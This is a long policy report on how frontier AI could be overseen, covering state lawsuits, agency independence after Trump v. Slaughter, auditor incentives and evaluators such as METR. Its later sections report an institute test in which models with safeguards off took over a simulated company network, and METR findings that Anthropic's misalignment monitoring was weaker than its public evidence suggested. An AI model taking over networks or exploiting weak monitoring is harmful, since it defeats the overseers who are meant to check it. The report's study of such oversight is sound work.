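| Eight states | The states | Penalties, changes to ChatGPT and limits on self-improving models | Filed in October |
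| Colorado | xAI, joined by the Justice Department | An end to the 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination | State agreed not to enforce it, then replaced it |
| Minnesota | xAI | Suspension of a ban on "nudification" tools | Refused; xAI appealed |
| California | xAI | Suspension of a law on disclosing training data | Refused; xAI appealed |

The Colorado case came four months after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the department asked to join on 24 April. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never before joined a suit against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes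 between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

No judge ruled on that argument. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed the same afternoon to stop enforcing the law, and the judge approved the agreement within hours. Weiser, a Democrat, had fought the administration in dozens of other cases, so he probably didn't give up this one out of fear. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already sceptical of the law, and the state was about to replace it. Still, one official's decision not to defend the law had the same immediate effect as a defeat in court.

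Where states did defend their laws, xAI failed to get them suspended. Minnesota's law bans tools that generate realistic nude images of people from clothed ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI said the law restricted too much speech. The judge relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing, which it did nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that in September the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. A federal court in California also refused to suspend the disclosure law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of that decision on appeal.

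In both kinds of suit, the plaintiffs ask a judge to override a balance that elected legislators struck, but the challengers to state laws have the easier task. They can point to a specific text and a constitutional right, and a court that agrees only has to forbid enforcement, whereas the nonprofits need a court to create a new restriction and supervise it.

The Justice Department's choice of cases will show whether it applies its principles evenly. When it joined the Colorado suit, a senior official said success in AI depended on "removing barriers to innovation". Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight would, if granted, create a much greater barrier than Colorado's law did. The equal protection argument does not fit Florida's case, so the department would need a different legal theory to oppose it. But if it keeps challenging Democratic states'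 AI laws and never objects when Republican officials try to halt a developer's work, it will be hard to attribute that pattern to concern for innovation.

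## Independent agencies: what protects them from politicians and from industry

Attorneys general answer to voters and the Justice Department answers to the president, so politics can affect which AI companies they sue. For about a century, the usual American remedy was the independent agency, whose leaders the president could not fire over policy disagreements. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that such an agency license AI models. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress, as Wilf-Townsend notes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026).

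In June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ruled out that design. But protection from dismissal is only one part of independence, and it does little to limit industry influence.

### Eight parts of independence

Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers had focused too much on whether a president can fire an agency's leaders. Other features of an agency, such as its funding and its ability to publish information, can matter as much, particularly when the threat comes from the industry it regulates.

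| Part | How it can help | Against politicians? | Against industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The law can require expertise, Senate approval or no recent industry ties | Partly | Partly |
| Removal | Leaders who can be fired only for misconduct can refuse an improper order | Yes | Only when industry works through politicians |
| Fixed terms | Leaders can outlast the government that chose them, if it cannot fire them | Yes | A little |
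| Several members | Outsiders must persuade more than one person, and a dissenter can object publicly | Yes | Yes |
| Own funding | Politicians cannot easily punish the agency through its budget | Yes | No, if companies bargain over the fees |
| Pay | Staff gain less by moving to a company | Little | Yes |
| Technical staff | They can check a company's claims and notice when someone alters a finding | Yes | Yes |
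| Right to publish | Outsiders can compare a decision with the evidence | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Halden asks a friend in the White House to have a bad test report withdrawn. An agency head who is protected from dismissal can refuse, and a legal duty to publish leaves the agency less discretion for the White House to influence. If Halden instead offers the agency head a well-paid job, protection from dismissal doesn't help. Good pay at the agency, a second member who has to sign the report, and engineers who know what the tests found would be better safeguards against such an offer.

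### Independence on paper and in practice

An agency's formal independence is its legal protection from outside direction. Its actual independence is how free it is from such direction in practice, which may be more or less than the law provides.

Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) measures formal independence by scoring agencies from 0 to 1 on five subjects: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its powers. The overall score is the average of the five. Each subject has several questions, including one on dismissal of the agency's head. An agency scores 0.67 on that question if the government can remove the head only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if the government can do so at will.

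This averaging can understate the most important protections. Dismissal is one of six questions about the agency's head, so an agency that loses its protection against dismissal scores about 0.11 lower on that subject and only 0.02 lower overall. But a president who can fire the head can get around several of the other protections.

In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Jennifer Selin recorded 50 legal features of 321 US federal agencies. She used a statistical model, rather than fixed weights, to find which features tended to occur together. The results fell along two dimensions: how far the law limits politicians' choice of an agency's leaders, and how far it limits their review of the agency's decisions. An AI agency could therefore have a balanced board and still have to send every draft rule to the White House for review.

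Gilardi and Selin both measured formal independence, meaning the independence that agencies have in law. Martino Maggetti studied independence in practice by looking at how 16 Western European regulators dealt with politicians and with the companies they regulated. He concluded in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

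Presidents have always influenced the FTC by appointing commissioners and choosing its chair, as Lawfare points out. The law firm Weil adds that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement before the Supreme Court's decision, although job protection may once have given commissioners from the other party a voice.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

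In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A 1914 law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three.

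In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The FTC used executive power when it made binding rules, decided cases against companies itself and filed civil suits for the government. Roberts also argued that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from politics, because Congress gains influence instead. He cited Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* on this point, although Kagan, by then a justice, joined the dissent.

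Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice and left its limits unclear. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, ruling 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that the central bank's governors could keep their protection because the bank follows the tradition of national banks that early Congresses created. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far. An AI agency probably has no comparable eighteenth-century precedent to rely on.

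### What Congress can still build

An AI agency that writes binding rules, grants licences or fines companies will almost certainly need leaders the president can dismiss at will. A body that only tests models and reports what it finds might be exempt from this requirement. The Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may only help Congress legislate, and it declined to say exactly where executive power begins.

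Congress already has a body of this kind in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss them. An AI testing office set up like the GAO could tell the public that Halden's model breaks into hospital networks, but it could not order Halden to delay the release. It might also have trouble making Halden cooperate. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court considers enforcing a law of Congress against private parties to be a use of executive power. An office within Congress might lack that power, so Congress might have to demand access itself.

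For an agency with stronger powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests procedural limits that Congress could impose, such as Senate approval of the agency's leaders, a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority vote. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to block a model. The president's allies could not use that power to punish a developer without persuading at least one member from outside the party.

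The president could still fire the two opposition members and leave their seats empty, after which the commission could not block anything. The voting rule would then prevent political attacks on companies, but it would not prevent neglect, which might suit companies that want no enforcement. The Bulwark describes a pending bill on cryptocurrency markets as a test of whether Congress will try to stop one party from controlling such commissions.

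The decision may also affect technical staff. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal it was notable that the Court mentioned no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents support them. If those protections weakened, engineers who refused to change a result might be fired along with their director.

### Central banks and the value of a believable promise

The best-known evidence for independence comes from central banks. A politician who promises low inflation may want to cut interest rates before an election. Workers and companies expect this, so they push up wages and prices in advance. A central bank that does not face elections can make a more believable promise.

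Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably lower growth or higher unemployment.

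Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that where the financial industry was powerful, it pushed for low inflation and also defended the central bank's independence. Private banks usually lose when inflation is unexpectedly high, because borrowers repay them in money that is worth less. On this view, legal independence would do little to lower inflation without the industry's support.

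Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often the central bank's governor changed. A review of 59 studies by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) found that journals had favoured positive results, but that even after allowing for this, independence had a real effect on inflation.

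Independence probably helps, but it may work less well for AI than it does for inflation. Everyone can see the inflation rate each month, so a government can set a target of 2% and judge the central bank by it. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and an agency that has prevented one may look much like an agency that did nothing useful. If Posen was right, an independent AI agency would also need a powerful group that wants it to succeed, perhaps banks and insurers that fear cyberattacks.

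### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

Company fees can protect an agency from budget cuts but may also make it serve the companies. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products and, in return, has aimed to finish reviews by set deadlines. Fees now cover about two-thirds of its spending on regulating human drugs.

The GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.47% of the new drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.10% of those approved in the eight years before. The increase is too small to prove much. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved patients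 between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were more than five times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA review deadline as for drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but a fuller analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 also linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

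A company pays the FDA's application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the fee does not directly reward approval. The industry has more influence when it negotiates deadlines and other goals with the FDA before Congress renews the fees every five years. At first, the law also barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. An AI agency could charge Halden fees and remain independent of it if Congress set the fees, Halden owed them whatever the tests found, and the agency could spend them on checking models after release.

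### The regulator that sold drilling rights

The Minerals Management Service, an office in the Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments to the government and inspected their facilities for safety. More drilling brought in more revenue, but stricter inspections could slow drilling. In the Gulf of Mexico, the service had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities.

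In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The next month, the Interior Department's inspector general reported on earlier misconduct at the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight, and that the service also lacked money and expertise.

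The Interior Department split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The split removed a conflict of interest, but doing it earlier might not have prevented the explosion. The commission put most of the immediate blame on decisions by BP and its contractors, and a separate safety agency with the same 55 inspectors would still have missed a great deal. Independence from industry alone would not have been enough either, because politicians from both parties wanted the oil and the money.

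The US testing centre has a similar mix of duties, because it both examines American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the centre's director also joined talks with Anthropic in June about restoring the models the Commerce Department had restricted. The centre collects no revenue from developers, so its conflict of interest is weaker than the drilling regulator's.

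### Brussels, London and Washington compared

None of the three main government bodies that test frontier models is an independent agency. Each is an office inside a larger organisation that also wants its own AI industry to grow.

| Part | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | European Commission | Science and technology department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
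| Appointment of the head | By the Commission | By the department | By the Commerce Department |
| Removal of the head | The Commission can reassign its director | The department decides, within civil service rules | At will in practice |
| Fixed term | None for the director; five years for commissioners | None | None |
| Several members | Commissioners take the main decisions together | No board with legal powers | No |
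| Funding | EU budget | Department's budget, about £66 million a year in 2025 | About $10 million a year from Congress |
| Pay | EU scales | Up to about £145,000 advertised for researchers in 2025 | Federal scales |
| Technical staff | Its own, plus a panel of up to 60 independent experts | A large research staff for a government body | A small staff |
| What it can compel | Documents, access to models and changes to them | Nothing | Nothing |
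| Right to publish | The Commission must list models with systemic risk but protect trade secrets | None in law, though it publishes often | None in law; officials paused reports in June 2026 |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers and formal protections. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts. The expert panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which makes the problem harder for officials to ignore.

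But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. In September 2025 it postponed a planned antitrust fine on Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, and imposed a fine of €2.95 billion a few days later. The Commission was willing to act against a large American company, but the delay shows how a decision that should depend on the law can be affected by a trade dispute. A separate agency would have had less reason to consider trade, but also less political influence when Washington complained.

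The UK AI Security Institute has almost no formal independence, yet it publishes more useful evidence than one would expect from its legal position. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute explained that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

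Such detail lets outsiders judge how worried to be, and an institute that discloses its own mistake is easier to trust. However, the institute can run such a test only if OpenAI agrees to provide a model without safeguards. The institute released its report about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so the report could not have delayed the launch. The institute also agreed with OpenAI, which had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk. A better test of the institute's independence would be a report that contradicted a developer's safety claims shortly before a launch. The developer could respond by withholding its next model, and a minister hoping for a new data centre might prefer a less critical report.

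### Freedom from politicians can mean dependence on industry

An agency without a president or minister to defend it needs support from somewhere else, and the industry it regulates is usually the group that pays most attention. Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that many American commissions had come to depend on industry in this way. They were created in response to public anger, but the public then lost interest, and the commissions had to deal with the companies without its support. He thought their separation from the president made the problem worse.

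In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulatory agency. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

Bernstein's account fits some agencies better than others, as Carpenter's work on the FDA suggests. Agencies under close political control can also serve industry, as the drilling regulator did from inside a cabinet department. Independence from politicians therefore does not cause capture by itself, but it removes one check on the agency, so an independent agency needs more protection from industry, including expert staff and published findings. In the Laffont and Tirole model, a reward makes honesty worth more to officials than a company's favour,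 but this also requires a legislature willing to pay the reward.

Insulation also weakens an agency's democratic mandate. Wilf-Townsend favours more insulation for AI oversight but considers absolute independence neither possible nor worth seeking, because a major industry needs public accountability. Protecting only an agency's measuring and publishing weakens that mandate much less.

### The proposals for a new American agency

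The White House had opposed a new federal AI regulator, but members of Congress had proposed several by December. Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also handle competition and data protection. They argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the US government keeps stretching old laws to cover new technology, and that rules for a few AI companies would leave out the search engines, cloud services and data markets that AI relies on.

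An agency with such a broad remit might be harder for one industry to capture, because many groups would support it. But Google and Meta, among others, operate in several of these markets, so they would have more reasons to lobby it than a company like Anthropic. A president would also gain more ways to punish a company, since the same officials could question its safety tests, its data and its mergers.

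The bills in Congress are narrower. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with government power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release and would rely on outside organisations for testing.
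- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use outside organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The Commerce Department is a questionable home for an AI regulator because its job is to promote business. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would also have put an AI safety office there. Commerce already employs the government's main civilian AI testers, so a new regulator could start sooner there than in an agency built from nothing. After *Slaughter*, moving the regulator to a separate commission would not protect its leaders from dismissal, though it would separate oversight from trade promotion.

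The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to protect the person in charge. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the outside organisations. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries, and suggests that the difference is an accidental leftover from an earlier draft.

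Senate confirmation would let senators reject a president's loyalist or an industry insider. If the secretary made the appointment instead, Congress might be able to protect the officer from dismissal. Older Supreme Court cases let Congress limit the dismissal of some junior officers whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* did not clearly overrule them. But the Court has confined that exception to officers with limited duties and no power over policy, so it would not cover an under secretary who writes binding rules. It might still cover the head of a testing unit who only measures models and reports the results.

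Congress can do more through money and staff. The June draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act would have given the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Three years of promised money would make it harder for a single hostile committee or president to cut off the centre's funding, unless Congress took the money back. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would know more about the models than officials who rely on company reports. But they would work alongside company staff every day, which could lead to the cultural capture that Kwak described in banking, unless the government rotated them between companies.

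The FINRA-style regulator that Bessent helped to plan would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. People familiar with the plan called the regulator independent, but the president can now probably dismiss the commission's members. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the regulator was meant to satisfy both AI companies tired of unpredictable decisions and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. Those financial firms could become the outside supporters that Posen thought independence needs.

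The order in which powers take effect also affects the risk of political misuse. Hashim and colleagues point out that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt models, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Early emergency powers are useful because a dangerous model may appear before officials have written standards. But they would also let a political appointee stop a company's product before most of the new system was working. Congress could reduce that risk by making each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless the secretary published the evidence or gave it to a court in secret, and also showed that similar models had received the same treatment.

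## Private auditors and other ways of dividing oversight

Two of the three bills in Congress that would create an AI regulator leave the testing of models to outside organisations. A third-party auditor is a body outside both the company and government that checks the company's claims. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, it has one clear advantage over an agency, because the president cannot dismiss its head. But it often depends on the companies it checks for money and access to models.

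### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give private bodies a larger role than most proposals do. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. They think governments face two problems. Officials cannot turn general legal duties into technical requirements fast enough. If officials leave the details to industry standards bodies, private companies end up making choices about values that voters should control. Their solution has three steps:

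1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at a bank, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government continues to audit them afterwards.
3. Every company covered by the law must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one.

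A private regulator could write requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations, much as an agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition to produce new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. One regulator could hold licences in several countries, which might make it easier to oversee companies that sell worldwide.

Suppose the government decides that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get hacking help from a model should succeed. One regulator might hire people to attack Halden's model, while another might monitor how customers use it. Halden could pick the cheaper service, and the government would only have to check that the success rate stayed within the limit.

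Judging private regulators by their results works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare to count. Suppose a careless regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The regulator would still have about a 60% chance of a perfect record after ten years. The government would then have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes the technical expertise that officials lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every problem.

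### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that accepted oversight would receive a safe harbour, but they would still be liable under civil rights and consumer protection laws. The oversight would extend to a company's research practices and the models it uses only internally.

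Ball prefers private bodies partly because he expects politics to distort a central regulator. Frontier models may soon do a significant share of a society's thinking, with large effects on culture, the economy and government. Any party in power would therefore benefit from controlling a single agency that oversaw those models. If several competing bodies oversaw them instead, a single appointment would not give a party that control.

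The government would still decide which bodies to authorise. A president who wanted to punish Halden could withdraw the authorisation of the body that certified it, and Halden would lose its legal protection until another body certified it. Ball's design would make such an attack slower and more visible than a phone call to an agency head, but only if the law limits the grounds for withdrawal and lets the private body appeal.

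### Where the bills stand

California has gone furthest towards licensing such bodies, which American bills usually call independent verification organisations. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, backed SB 813, which would have protected certified companies from some liability. One version of the bill would have created a state commission to choose the verification bodies, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill stalled in 2025 and that Fathom planned to return with a different form of legal protection.

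SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It relies on an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, to select and regulate the verification bodies, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to act. California may therefore have no working system for another year.

The Virginia General Assembly has only ordered a study. Its *Chapter 426* asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on verification bodies and, if the commission favoured them, on whether the state could license them.

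The US House discussion draft of June 2026 would have required verification bodies to hold a federal licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would also have barred states from regulating model development for three years, and that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the licensed bodies but had not passed by early December.

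The EU relies on outside evaluators without licensing them as a profession. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice directs developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. The AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to audit a company's evaluation procedures.

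Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those converging on independent verification. Their support could mean that they want credible checks, or that they would rather choose their own auditor than be assigned an inspector.

### Why an auditor might please its client

Suppose Halden pays an auditor $10 million a year. If the auditor writes an honest but damaging report, there is a 50% chance that Halden will hire someone else next year, so honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If it writes a falsely favourable report, there is a 5% chance that the government will notice and withdraw the auditor's licence, which is worth $60 million, so lying costs it $3 million on average. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore lie.

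The government could fix this by raising the chance of detection above about 8%, or by taking the choice of auditor away from Halden. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried both remedies in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers made three changes:

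- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.

In the second year they also paid auditors in the second group more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups were more honest under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

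Average emissions from factories in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment is the best evidence available on how to pay auditors, but the researchers introduced the main changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The regulator could already punish factories severely, so an honest report had consequences, whereas in most of the United States an honest report on a frontier model would trigger no penalty.

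A measurement of smoke is also much easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI model. A second team could rerun a hacking test and compare the scores, but it would have more trouble checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. Assigning auditors at random would stop them from skewing results to keep clients, but it would not fix this measurement problem.

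### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank unhappy with one agency's rating could go to another. The official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those securities were eventually downgraded.

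Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies, like many investors, did not expect house prices to fall nationwide. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie isolated the effect of who pays in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

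Congress had recently seen what happened when banks chose the agencies that rated their securities. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign rating agencies to the most complex securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it, so banks could still choose their raters.

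The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Aviation oversight is therefore less independent than Khanna suggested when he objected to the White House accord on the grounds that airlines may not certify their own planes. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of this arrangement. The FAA left much of the approval work to Boeing, including the safety assessment of new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

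In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in a House committee's 2020 investigation, 39% of the employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The FAA therefore depended on Boeing for both the people who checked the aircraft and the information they checked.

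However, the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. An AI regulator that delegates testing would need similar powers, and enough engineers of its own to recognise a bad safety assessment.

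### AI evaluators who depend on access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It still depends on their permission to examine unreleased models and internal records. Its work with Anthropic in 2026 shows what an evaluator can say under that constraint.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's report to rely on.

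The October review was about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

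Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Criticism this severe suggests that the evaluator was not captured. But when a company holds a veto, outsiders cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews. A public register that listed every evaluation when it began would make a missing report easy to notice.

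In mid-October, Anthropic began to give METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as employee-like and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. That is a form of operational dependence, although it is hard to see how they could examine the internal systems without it.

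Greater access for an auditor led to more secrecy about its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check how METR interpreted it.

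METR also used its new access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from the work.

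Gyges is right about authority, since METR can tell the public that Anthropic's case is weak but cannot make Anthropic do anything about it. The social ties are also the kind that Kwak thought had influenced bank regulators. Gyges's suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight is less convincing, because METR's reports have given Anthropic's critics some of their best evidence.

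Evaluators also depend on employees who tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

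The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

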